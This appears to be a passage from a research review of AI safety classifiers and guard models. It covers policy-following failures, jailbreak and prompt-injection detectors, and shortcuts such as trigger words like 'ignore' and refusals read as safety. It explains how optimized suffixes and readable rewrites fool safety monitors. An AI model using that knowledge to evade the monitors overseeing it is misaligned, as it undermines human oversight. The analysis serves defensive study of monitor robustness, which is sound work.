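No method achieved both aims in more than 6% of cases. Simply asking PaLM 2 to disguise a comment's toxicity fooled Perspective 48% of the time but achieved both aims in 2.4% of cases, and Lal and colleagues report results for this method only for identity attacks. Asking PaLM 2 to first explain why the comment was toxic fooled Perspective 57% of the time but never achieved both aims.

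If fooling Perspective were independent of containing the hidden kind of harm, the combined share would be about the product of the other two shares. For discover-then-adapt and identity attacks, that product is 5.6%, close to the actual 5.0%. All 15 combined figures in the table are below their products. The largest gap is for obscenity, where Polyjuice scored 0.8% against a product of 6.6%. Perspective reacts strongly to swear words, so a comment that becomes obscene usually stops fooling it.

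The results in the table are not enough to rank the methods on the combined measure. Lal and colleagues averaged each figure over samples of 50 comments, so even the best result, 5.4%, is fewer than three comments per sample. Discover-then-adapt also had an advantage, because the hidden kind was missing from the seeds but not from PaLM 2's list. That list included threats, and about half of its entries were prejudices such as racism, sexism and homophobia, which identity attacks express. This may be why the method produced more identity attacks than any other hidden kind.

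### Errors in the two measures

PaLM 2 also answered a yes-or-no question about whether each comment contained the hidden kind of harm. Lal and colleagues checked its answers on CivilComments samples in which half the comments contained the kind in question. PaLM 2 agreed with the raters' labels 76% of the time for insults, 79% for threats and 84 to 86% for the other three kinds. They considered this good enough, but the error rates are large compared with the shares in the table.

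PaLM 2's accuracy on identity attacks was 84%. It found identity attacks in only 3.8% of the comments from one method, so its false alarm rate there must have been below the 16% that equal error rates in both directions would imply. If its error rates were the same on the test sample, it must have missed more than a quarter of the real identity attacks to score only 84%. The 26% reported for discover-then-adapt would then correspond to a true share of 33 to 38%.

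The 34% for obscenity after synonym replacement is suspicious for another reason. Replacing words with synonyms seldom makes a comment obscene, so PaLM 2 may have judged some of the seeds obscene before any program changed them. Lal and colleagues don't report scores for the unchanged seeds, which would have shown how much each method added. The categories are also blurred in the paper's own example. The paper labels the comment about Hitler an identity attack in one place, but elsewhere presents the rewritten version as an identity attack found by a search that started with no identity attacks.

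A more basic weakness of adversarial success is that it assumes the rewritten comment is still toxic. Lal and colleagues made this a requirement of the task but don't report checking it. One of their examples replaces a swear word with "insane" in an angry comment about Maryland, and Perspective could reasonably label the milder version non-toxic. Polyjuice's negations and deletions can remove an insult, so its success rates of 35 to 49% probably overstate how often Perspective was wrong. The combined figure is less affected by this problem, since a comment that really contains a threat or an identity attack is normally toxic. However, that figure depends on PaLM 2's judgment.

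Even with perfect measurements, the experiment would not show how Perspective handles an unfamiliar harm. Perspective had almost certainly been trained on examples of all five kinds, because Jigsaw had collected the labels. The low combined scores mean only that the search seldom found examples of the hidden kind that Perspective misclassified.

Researchers could measure extrapolation by training a new classifier on CivilComments without any threats and then testing it on threats. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) uses this design for guard models, with a training set that excludes the failures in seven test sets. According to the paper, inputs that are truly unfamiliar to existing guard models are hard to find. The pretraining text for the paper's own guard models may still have included such failures.

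### A classifier trained only on cyberattacks

Martin and Roger started with Qwen3, a family of language models from Alibaba. Each training prompt contained a written policy and a conversation, and the model had to answer with a single token, 1 if the conversation matched the policy and 0 if it didn't. Only that token counted toward the loss.

For the cyber classifier, Martin and Roger generated about 50,000 conversations from a policy on cyber harm. A language model invented personas and scenarios, then wrote conversations that the policy would block and others that it would allow, such as questions from people defending their own systems. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the conversations, and Martin and Roger filtered them by grade. The instructions specified clear-cut cases, so the training data contained few borderline ones.

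They then tested the trained model in two ways and found two failures:

- Overflowing: with a prompt that asked only about cyberattacks, the model also flagged chemical harm and misinformation.
- Sticking: when the prompt changed to "Is the user French?" and the conversations still concerned cyber harm, the model kept answering yes to the harmful ones. Before training, it would have answered the question correctly.

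Martin and Roger conclude that the model inferred its task from the training data instead of reading the prompt. The training gave it little reason to read the prompt. For a policy r, a conversation x and a correct label y, the loss is

−ln P(y | r, x)

If r is the same in every example, a model that ignores r can reach the same loss as one that uses it. Similarly, if the only harmful conversations in the training set are about cyberattacks, the rules "flag cyberattacks" and "flag anything harmful" agree on every example. The data fit both rules, as they do with "green" and "grue", and training produced the broader one.

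Training on 42,000 cyber conversations did not damage the 8-billion-parameter model's general ability to follow instructions. The model scored 0.854 on IFEval, a benchmark of that ability, before the training and 0.856 afterwards. A developer who relied on IFEval would have missed the sticking, which appeared when a new question accompanied familiar-looking text.

Further training on ordinary instructions and answers largely corrected both failures and only slightly reduced performance on cyber harm. Martin and Roger recommend doing the classification training first, because simply mixing the two kinds of examples dilutes it. An instruction example contributes about 4,000 tokens to the loss, while a classification example contributes only one.

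It remains uncertain how large the two failures are in practice. Martin and Roger chart the model's confidence as log-odds, ln(P(yes)/P(no)), but don't report how many verdicts were wrong. A rise from −6 to −2, for example, would multiply the odds of "yes" by 55 and still leave the verdict at "no". The result also comes from a single family of models.

### When flagging an unseen harm is correct

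Overflowing is an error only if the written policy excludes the other harms. The table gives the correct verdicts for three messages under three policies, assuming neither harmful request comes from a French user.

| Written policy | Request for a cyberattack | Request for a chemical weapon | French user's question about cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag cyberattacks | flag | pass | pass |
| Flag serious harm of any kind | flag | flag | pass |
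| Flag French users | pass | pass | flag |

A classifier that flags harm in general, regardless of its prompt, always gives the verdicts in the middle row. If the policy covers serious harm of any kind, its verdict on the chemical weapon is a correct extrapolation. If the policy covers only cyberattacks, the same verdict is a false positive, and if the policy is about French users, all three verdicts are wrong. To distinguish this classifier from one that follows its policy, a tester has to run a counterfactual test that changes the policy and keeps the text fixed.

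The wording of a real policy can make it debatable whether a request should be flagged. Martin and Roger describe the prompt in their overflow test as narrow, and their chart shows it as "Is this a cyber attack?" But the full cyber policy in their appendix opens by blocking requests "seeking to harm systems or people", and it also covers stalking and scams. Flagging a request for a chemical weapon would arguably be right under that wording, since the request seeks to harm people. If the classifier received the full policy in the overflow test, some of the apparent overflow was correct.

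A classifier can also recognize a new harm domain but misjudge which conversations in it to flag. The cyber policy allows educational questions, but Martin and Roger's chemical policy covers any conversation about making or obtaining Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled group under the Chemical Weapons Convention, with no exception for students. A classifier that carried over the cyber policy's distinction between malicious and curious users would wrongly allow some chemical questions.

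How much an overflow matters depends on the system around the classifier. If the cyber classifier flags a request for nerve gas, this causes no problem for an operator who blocks everything that any of several classifiers flags, but an operator who sends each classifier's flags to a specialist team will send the request to the wrong people. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shieldstral* that content suitable for a cybersecurity research tool could be deeply harmful on a mental health platform, so a guard model that gives such content the same verdict in both places must be wrong in one of them.

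### Guard models given new rules

Some newer guard models take the policy as part of their input, so operators can change the rules without retraining the model. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) introduces DynaBench, a test of how well models apply such policies, with 543 conversations between users and chatbots. The policies are mostly business rules, such as a ban on giving discounts, and no individual rule appears in both the training and test sets. Some policies reverse the usual verdict, for example by allowing anatomical terms in a medical setting or forbidding language that standard harm categories permit.

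Guard models trained on fixed categories of harm scored very low. Meta's LlamaGuard3 reached an F1 of 13.1 and WildGuard reached 20.9, although they averaged 72.1 and 80.0 on six ordinary safety benchmarks. DynaGuard-8B, which Hoover and colleagues trained on harm data and business rules, reached 73.1.

They also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on different data to see what transferred. WildGuard's test set measures the detection of ordinary harms here.

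| Training data | F1 on ordinary harms | F1 on new business rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| Harmful and harmless text | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| Business rules | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| Both, with twice as many examples | 74.5 | 71.8 |

Training on business rules considerably improved the model's performance on harm, even though those rules included no standard list of harms. Training on harm hardly helped with business rules. Part of the gain on harm came from training the model to reason before answering. With labels alone, the business rules raised F1 on ordinary harms only to 53.2. The model had presumably read about violence and crime in pretraining, so it may have learned how to apply a rule to what it already knew.

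Training on one set of policies doesn't always transfer well. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that adding policies from the training portion of PolicyGuardBench, a benchmark of rule violations, raised a small guard model's score on that benchmark from 64.8 to 70.3. The gains on two other benchmarks were minor.

Good scores on new rules also don't prove that a guard model is applying the specific rule a conversation breaks. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took DynaBench conversations that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, which changed the correct verdict to "safe". Qwen3-4B switched its verdict to "safe" 64% of the time, or 82% when it reasoned first, while DynaGuard-8B switched only 36% of the time. When Li and colleagues deleted the whole policy, the models judged almost everything safe. DynaGuard-8B evidently needed some policy to flag a conversation, but often didn't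 need the rule that the conversation broke.

The percentages make the comparison with Qwen3-4B look clearer than it is. With the full policy, Qwen3-4B had an F1 of only 26.9, compared with 56.6 for DynaGuard-8B. Together with the models' accuracies, these scores imply that Qwen3-4B caught well under half as many violations as DynaGuard-8B. Li and colleagues were also promoting a competing guard model. But DynaGuard-8B's 36% is still low, and it resembles sticking, since the verdict stays the same after its justification is removed.

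Features of the policy text can also be spurious triggers. When Li and colleagues reordered the rules, which should not affect the verdicts, DynaGuard-8B's accuracy on another benchmark fell from 81.7% to an average of 74.2%. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports a similar test on general-purpose models used as safety judges. Adding irrelevant details to a policy, such as version numbers and notes about a review committee, changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. The paper suggests that the models treated the official-looking details as a sign of strictness.

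Training on a single policy can also make a classifier too permissive. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), researchers labeled images under five levels of policy, trained a model on each level and tested it on all five. A model trained by ordinary supervised learning on the policy at one end of the scale labeled everything safe.

### Harmful text from the wrong category

Calvi and colleagues built their training data to stop a classifier from ignoring the question it is asked. A language model rewrote a harmless text so that it fell into one category of harm but not a neighboring one. They then trained the classifier on the new text twice, once with a question about the first category, where the answer was yes, and once with a question about the neighboring category, where the answer was no. A classifier that ignores the question can get only one of the two right. The final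 classifier, Shieldstral, has 3 billion parameters.

For testing, Calvi and colleagues designed a new set of 52 categories and paired each question with texts that matched it and texts from a neighboring category. The neighboring texts are also harmful, so the share of them that a model flags directly measures overflowing. The paper reports only recall and precision, but that share can be estimated from those two figures and the proportion of texts that came from neighboring categories. The untrained model flagged nothing and was right 37.8% of the time, so that proportion is 37.8%.

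| Version of the classifier | Recall | Precision | F1 | Neighboring texts flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on public data | 46% | 91% | 61 | about 10% |
| Trained on public data and generated pairs | 95% | 76% | 84 | about 50% |
| Three models merged | 86% | 92% | 89 | about 13% |
| Flagging everything (calculated) | 100% | 62% | 77 | 100% |

Calvi and colleagues cite an F1 of 61.1 as evidence that a classifier trained only on public data generalizes to unseen policies. Flagging everything would have produced a higher F1. The high precision partly supports their claim, since the classifier did distinguish between neighboring categories, but it missed more than half the violations.

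The generated pairs greatly improved recall and F1, but they also raised the share of neighboring texts flagged from about a tenth to about half. Much of the improvement therefore came from flagging more harmful text of every kind, though the pairs were meant to teach the opposite. Merging the weights of both trained versions with those of a general instruction-following model lowered the share of neighboring texts flagged to about 13%. Most of that reduction probably came from the version trained on public data, because merging in the instruction-following model alone had almost no effect on precision.

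The language models that wrote the training data also wrote the validation set used for these figures. On a separate test set written by other models, the merged version reached an F1 of 91.3, compared with 94.1 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a larger guard model that reasons about a supplied policy before answering. Ten of the test's 12 broad category groups had a loose counterpart in Shieldstral's training data, so the test mainly covers redrawn boundaries between familiar harms and provides less evidence about entirely new harm domains.

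Applying several policies at once is harder still. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) counts a model as correct on a text only if its labels are right under every policy supplied. The larger model met this standard for 46.3% of texts and the smaller one for 43.6%, compared with 32.5% and 32.1% for the models they were built from. The standard is strict, since a model with 90% accuracy on each of seven independent policies would get all seven right only 48% of the time.

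OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests that a dedicated classifier may be preferable for more complex risks. Developers who choose a dedicated classifier for its accuracy need to check whether it still applies the old policy each time they revise it, because the text the classifier receives will still look like its training data.

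## Jailbreak and prompt-injection detectors

Jailbreak and prompt-injection detectors look for attempts to manipulate a language model, whatever the subject of the text. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, for example by presenting the request as part of a play. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in an email, web page, program output or other material that the model reads while working for someone else, so that the model will obey the attacker. The detectors are safety classifiers that label text as "attack" or "harmless". Most of the specialized ones are small, because they have to check every message. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) reports times of about 15 milliseconds per text for a small detector and almost eight seconds for the general-purpose model GPT-4o.

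A prompt injection is hard to recognize from its wording alone. A request to forward the latest invoice is normal when the user types it but an attack when it appears in a stranger's email, and a detector that receives only the request has to classify both the same way. Attacks do tend to use certain phrases, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions, but a detector that learns these phrases is prone to relying on them as a shortcut.

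### How an optimized suffix works inside a detector

A gradient-guided search against a detector usually leaves the prompt unchanged and adds a suffix, a short run of tokens chosen to change the detector's output. The standard algorithm is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), and its suffixes mostly look like gibberish. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors*, presented at ICML 2026, traces how such suffixes fool four BERT-family classifiers.

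Each layer of these classifiers has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text. Every position has a key, a list of numbers that helps determine how much information moves from it to other positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part processes each position separately, using units called neurons.

Activation patching shows which of these parts carry the attack. It compares two runs of the classifier, one on text with the suffix and one on comparison text without it. The experimenter copies one internal value from the second run into the first and lets the rest of the computation continue. If a harmful prompt scores 0.1 with the suffix and 0.8 after the copy, that value carried most of the attack's effect. Patching every value separately takes a long time, so researchers also use a shortcut called attribution patching, which estimates the effect from a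 gradient:

change in z ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂z/∂a

Here a is the value in the attacked run, a′ is the value in the other run, and z is the number from which the classifier computes its score. Atanasova and colleagues used the same kind of estimate to pick trigger words for a claim verifier.

All four classifiers had the same two-stage circuit. In the early layers, MLP neurons at the suffix's positions built up the signal that changed the verdict. The attention keys at those positions then routed it to the rest of the text. Independent searches also converged on a small set of MLP neurons. The researchers interpreted these neurons and used what they learned to write readable adversarial examples. These examples also worked against NemoGuard, a family of guard models about ten times as large.

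The convergence shows that the weakness is a stable property of a classifier, since searches that hit random blind spots would keep finding different ones. The transfer to NemoGuard suggests that the interpretations captured something that different models share. The strength of this evidence depends on how often guard models err on readable rewordings in general. *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested 15 guard models and found that simple changes such as typos and veiled expressions evaded most of them. Some readable examples would therefore transfer by chance, so the fair comparison is with examples written from randomly chosen neurons.

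### Predictive features or artifacts

Researchers disagree about what optimized inputs reveal. Some think these inputs exploit features that do predict the label, even if people would never use them. Others think they are artifacts of one set of weights that appear only in inputs very unlike real text.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues for the first view using image classifiers. It defines a feature f as any function that assigns a number to an input x, and it writes the label y as +1 or −1. A feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, and robustly useful if that average stays positive after an attacker has made the most damaging change allowed to each input.

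The definitions also apply to text. Suppose that half of all prompts are attacks, that "ignore" appears in 60% of the attacks and 10% of the harmless prompts, and that f is +1 when the word is present and −1 when it is absent. The average of y · f(x) is then 0.5, so the feature is useful. If an attacker can add or remove the word at will, the average falls to −1, so the feature is not robust. Training only for accuracy does not penalize a detector for relying on this feature.

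To show that image classifiers use such features, Ilyas and colleagues changed each training picture slightly so that a standard classifier mistook it for another class, then labeled it with that wrong class. A picture that people still recognized as a dog might be labeled "cat". A new classifier trained only on these pictures did well on ordinary, correctly labeled ones. The small changes were the only useful link between pictures and labels, so they must have contained patterns typical of the new class.

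Ilyas and colleagues conceded that other adversarial examples might not use predictive features. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common each kind is. For each classifier they attacked, they trained four more copies that differed only in their random starting weights. An attack that uses a pattern in the data should affect the copies too. They call an attack that affects only its target an adversarial bug. Small random rotations, crops and color changes restored the correct label for about 86% of the images chosen because the attack did not transfer to the copies, compared with about 5% of ordinary attack images. Weak attacks produced many bugs, while stronger attacks mostly used predictive features.

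These results don't settle the question for text. A suffix is a large change, and large changes to images favored predictive features, but a suffix also takes the text far from anything in the training data.

The readable examples that transferred to NemoGuard are the best evidence for predictive features in text. *From Stories to Features* (2026) reports something similar in chat models, where GCG suffixes shifted the internal state toward recognizable concepts before the model generated any output. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was toward fulfilling requests written in cipher, which is a reasonable interpretation of a gibberish suffix. The shifts toward concepts such as harmful-content generation are weaker evidence because they may result from the attack's success rather than cause it.

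Disagreement between classifiers offers some evidence that adversarial suffixes exploit artifacts of a single classifier. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) proposes comparing the scores of two classifiers and raising an alarm when they diverge. With one pair, a DeBERTa classifier and Llama Guard, GCG suffixes set off the alarm for 37 of 49 prompts, while random suffixes of the same length set it off for only six. If the GCG suffixes had exploited a feature that both classifiers had learned, the two scores should have moved together. This evidence is limited, because the two classifiers may have learned different predictive features from different training data, and only three of the six pairs tested showed a clear difference between optimized and random suffixes.

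Work on chat models suggests that suffixes may also succeed by drawing attention, which requires no predictive feature. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* reports that suffix tokens often draw a disproportionate share of attention from the tokens that follow. Amplifying this effect raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it reduced success by up to 84%. This is compatible with the circuit in the BERT-family classifiers, where MLP neurons form a signal and attention keys then spread it. A suffix might need both to carry a signal the classifier responds to and to draw an unnatural amount of attention to that signal.

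*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) reports evidence for both sides from attacks on toxicity classifiers. The researchers switched off one attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) at a time. In classifiers trained on Jigsaw's comments, the same head mattered most for both normal classification and the attack. In classifiers trained on another dataset, ToxiGen, the heads used for normal classification hardly overlapped with those used by the attack. Yet the attack's most important head was the same for both datasets, in BERT and in RoBERTa. Such a weak point probably comes from the architecture or the pretrained weights, and it could make separate searches converge even if what they exploit doesn't help predict the label.

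The relabeling experiment would test detectors directly. Researchers would add suffixes to attacks until a detector passed them, then label these texts "harmless". They would also add suffixes to harmless prompts until the detector flagged them, then label those "attack". They would train a new classifier only on these texts and test it on ordinary prompts without suffixes. Every training prompt would be mislabeled if judged without its suffix, so any accuracy above 50% would have to come from predictive features in the suffixes.

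The right fix depends on whether the attack exploits a predictive but irrelevant feature or an artifact. Such a feature also occurs in ordinary text, where it causes errors without any attacker, and better training data can reduce the detector's reliance on it. An artifact matters mainly when someone is optimizing against the detector, and a second detector with different weights may be enough to catch the attack.

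### Leaving out a whole dataset

Detectors' reliance on irrelevant features also shows up in tests without any search. Fomin's classifiers, for example, lost accuracy on datasets left out of their training, and their internal features usually gave away a prompt's source. To find features that depended on a particular dataset, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full classifier with its weight after leaving out each dataset in turn:

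retention = lowest value of (weight without a dataset / weight with all datasets)

A feature counts as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5, meaning it loses more than half its weight or changes sign when some dataset is left out. In the classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%) were shortcuts. The cutoff is arbitrary, and the share would be 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7. Six of the 14 were much more common in malicious prompts than in harmless ones, so comparing frequencies alone would have made them look like good evidence of an attack.

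A feature can have low retention without being spurious. Six shortcut features depended on Mosscap, a dataset of attempts to extract a secret password. Every Mosscap prompt was malicious and came with the same system prompt about the password, so a feature that detects this system prompt would flag them all correctly without recognizing an attack. But Mosscap also supplied nearly all the password attacks in the collection, so a feature that does recognize such attacks would also lose its weight without Mosscap.

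Datasets that contain only one label explain only part of the drop in accuracy. On five datasets that mix malicious and harmless prompts, accuracy still fell by an average of 12.5 percentage points when the dataset was left out of training. Fomin also tried to remove information about the source by deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguish the datasets. This lowered average accuracy by 1.75 points, while deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one dataset of injections and fell by 34.4 on another. Some of the information that identifies a dataset therefore also helps to identify attacks, so it is difficult to remove one without the other. None of the seven remedies tested raised average accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

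Tests that leave out whole categories of attack give some evidence that the classifier extrapolates correctly. When all three datasets of indirect injections (those hidden in emails, tables or tool output) were left out of the training data, accuracy on them was 61.6%, compared with 62.3% when only the tested dataset was left out. Nearly all of these prompts are attacks, so the classifier caught well over half of them despite having seen hardly any indirect injections in training. Accuracy on plain harmful requests, by contrast, fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Accuracy on jailbreaks also did not fall much, but this is weaker evidence because other datasets in the training data still contained jailbreaks.

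How well a detector extrapolates also depends on the language model it is built on. When training left out InjecAgent, a dataset of injections in tool output, the classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of that dataset's attacks, and the one built on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* reports a similar limit for classifiers that predict from a chat model's internal state whether a jailbreak will succeed. They were accurate on familiar data, but what they learned transferred only to other attacks in the same family.

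### Why one guard model fell from 91.0% to 33.8%

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young's comparison of ten guard models, raises the question of whether the models score well because they were trained on the test prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the published prompts correctly and 33.8% of the new ones. But the new set also has a much higher share of harmful prompts, 135 of 145 compared with 800 of 1,300 in the published set. A guard model that never flagged anything would score 38% on the published set and 7% on the new one, a fall of 31 points without any change in its behavior.

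A fairer comparison uses only the harmful prompts. Each model's detection rate on these prompts can be calculated from its overall figures, but only as a range, because it is unknown how many of the ten new harmless prompts the model classified correctly. The table gives these ranges.

| Guard model | Accuracy, published prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful prompts caught, published (estimate) | Harmful prompts caught, new (estimate) |
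|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Llama Guard 3's accuracy fell by 26 points, but it caught about the same share of harmful prompts in both sets, so the drop comes from the different mix of harmful and benign prompts. The drops for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard reflect worse classification.

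Contamination, meaning that the published prompts were in the training data, would explain why the models that did best on those prompts had the largest drop in scores on the new ones. Young considers this possible but says these results cannot prove it. The models may also have learned the style of published jailbreaks without training on those prompts. Most of the published jailbreaks come from collections of role-play and similar tricks, while the new prompts mostly present a request as business or research. The difficulty of the new prompts alone is a less convincing explanation, because the two weaker models did about equally well on both sets. However, these models already missed at least half of the published attacks, so their scores had less room to fall.

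Some of the new labels are also debatable. One printed example is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and a guard model could reasonably let it through. But mislabeling would have to be very common to explain the result. Qwen3Guard caught at most 49 of the 135 prompts labeled harmful, so about 80 of the prompts it missed would have to be harmless for its detection rate to reach 90%.

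Rewriting the prompts would distinguish between the explanations. If adding a business framing made the published requests hard to detect, the framing would be the problem. Memorization would be more likely if a light paraphrase that kept the same role-play was enough to make them hard to detect.

Young also found that two guard models sometimes answered a prompt instead of classifying it. An automatic check for long, conversational replies flagged 13.6% of the responses from Nemotron-Safety-8B and 11.1% from Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B. Both are built on language models, and some prompts apparently made them act as chatbots again. A classifier that can only output a score doesn't have this problem.

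### Harmless prompts with trigger words

The opposite error, flagging harmless text, is easier to trace to particular words. Li and Liu built NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts that contain words typical of prompt injections. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless prompts, then looked for words with a large difference in rank:

Δr(w) = rank of w in harmless prompts − rank of w in attacks

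A word that ranks 20th by frequency in attacks and 2,000th in harmless prompts has a Δr of 1,980. A language model and three people with security expertise removed unsuitable words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 113 harmless prompts containing one of the remaining words, 113 containing two and 113 containing three.

Every prompt in NotInject is harmless, so a detector that flags nothing would score 100%. Guessing is therefore not a very informative baseline, though Li and Liu emphasize that several detectors did no better. It is more useful to compare each detector's false positive rate on NotInject with its rate on other harmless text, and to check how many attacks it catches.

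| Detector | Attacks caught | False positives, other harmless text | False positives, NotInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 97.1% | 73.2% | 99.1% |
| Deepset | 91.5% | 65.9% | 94.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 48.6% | 13.8% | 43.4% |
| Lakera Guard | 53.2% | 9.1% | 12.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 28.3% | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.1% | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| InjecGuard | 77.4% | 14.3% | 12.7% |

Prompt Guard flagged almost all of NotInject, but it also flagged nearly three quarters of the other harmless text, so a large part of its problem was that it flagged too much text in general. Trigger words more clearly affected ProtectAI's detector, whose false-positive rate was three times as high on NotInject as on the other harmless text. For example, it flagged a harmless question about whether the user can ignore a warning in some code. Llama Guard 3, which looks for harmful content, produced almost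 no false positives but missed most of the attacks.

Later tests show the same trade-off. At its default setting, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0.4% of harmless prompts in Fomin's collection but caught only 48.5% of jailbreaks and 37.3% of indirect injections. *Safety Reconstructed*, which also used NotInject, reports that Qwen3Guard had no false positives on prompts with one trigger word and four on the 113 prompts with three. ShieldGemma had none. These newer figures are much better, but Qwen3Guard and ShieldGemma, like Llama Guard 3, mainly detect harmful content.

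General-purpose models do well at this task. GPT-4o had the best average in Li and Liu's comparison, and *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that recent language models simply asked to classify a prompt did significantly better than specialized detectors. But the wording of the request can matter a great deal. When Fomin used Llama-3.1-8B as a judge, it caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections depending on its instructions, and the instructions that caught 93% also flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts.

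### Removing the trigger words

To reduce these false positives, Li and Liu ran a simple adversarial search. They trained a detector and then gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so each token that the detector flagged was an error, and no one had to label the results. Li and Liu then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless prompts from random combinations of the flagged tokens, added these prompts to the training data, and retrained the detector from scratch to produce InjecGuard.

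False positives on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and the share of attacks caught rose from 76.0% to 77.4%. Continuing to train the old detector on the new prompts reduced false positives only to 31.9%. The improvement on NotInject probably overstates the benefit, because the same language model wrote the new training prompts and the test prompts, following the same instructions. On harmless text from other sources, false positives fell only from 18.6% to 14.3%.

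Part of the problem came from an attempt to improve the detector. Before the search, Li and Liu had added 435 examples, less than 1% of the training data, mainly to cover injections in neglected formats such as spreadsheets and log files. This raised the share of attacks caught from 70.2% to 76.0%, but also raised the false positive rate on NotInject from 24.8% to 35.7%.

An existing method that discourages a model from relying on shortcuts reduced false positives about as much as the new harmless prompts with trigger words did, but the share of attacks caught fell to 65.5%. *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, 2025) likewise concludes that guard models rely too heavily on keywords, and that reducing this reliance is not enough because the models also have to learn the features that developers intended. The harmless prompts may have worked better because they gave the detector examples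 of what distinguishes an attack from an innocent use of the same word.

### Verifying a suspected shortcut

Neither the token search nor NotInject proves that a given word causes a false positive in a whole sentence. That requires a counterfactual test, which changes the word and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. Ravuru and Srivastava automated this test in UNMASK. UNMASK first screens each suspected feature by comparing how often a classifier wrongly predicts a label on text with and without that feature, much as the table above compares NotInject with other harmless text. To test a detector, one could replace "ignore" in the question about the code warning and check whether the detector still flags the question.

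UNMASK also searches for a wider range of features than Li and Liu's word ranking does. On toxic comments, the ten single words most closely tied to the label were all insults and none named a demographic group, while six of UNMASK's ten features did. Ravuru and Srivastava used nine of UNMASK's features to rebalance the data for BERT's final layer. The lowest accuracy for any combination of group and label rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while overall accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

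The procedure was not tested on jailbreak or prompt-injection detectors. It could be useful there because it can express features such as length or the number of formatting marks, which probably help reveal which dataset a text came from. But every feature has to be a short program that returns true or false for a text, so the procedure can't find shortcuts based on topic or overall style, and a business or research framing may be too loosely defined to express this way.

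The features behind the suffix-sensitive neurons would be good candidates for such a program because people have already turned them into readable text. Counting how often each feature appears with the label "harmless" in the training data would show whether it predicts that label, as Ilyas and colleagues' account requires.

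## Guard models that read a refusal as safety

Counting how often a feature appears with each label in the training data can reveal a possible shortcut before anyone attacks a classifier. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues did this for refusals in the training data of guard models that check a chatbot's responses. The suspected shortcut was in the chatbot's answer, whereas prompt detectors pick up shortcuts from the wording of requests. Feng and colleagues then tested whether guard models had learned to treat refusals as a sign of safety, and tried to remove this shortcut from the trained models.

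### The count

They examined WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train WildGuard, and GR-Train, the dataset used to train GuardReasoner, a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The table covers only responses to harmful prompts.

| Response | Label | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal | harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Compliance | harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
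| Compliance | harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

A classifier that ignored the content of these responses and labeled every refusal harmless and every compliance harmful would still match 89% of the labels in WildGuardMix and 93% in GR-Train. The two datasets are not independent evidence, because Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, took 86,759 of GR-Train's 127,544 samples from WildGuard's training data and added reasoning written by GPT-4o.

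### How the data became one-sided

To train a guard model, developers need both harmless and harmful responses to harmful prompts. Chatbots with safety training usually refuse such prompts, and models without it usually comply. Collecting responses from both kinds of model therefore produces many refusals among the harmless examples and hardly any among the harmful ones. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes using base models to write unsafe responses because models with safety training rarely produce them.

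*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) describes a related problem with classifiers that read a chat model's internal state. The harmful examples included requests that the model had answered, to help separate harm from refusal, but the models answered so few that refused requests still made up at least 95% of the harmful examples for 14 of the 15 models.

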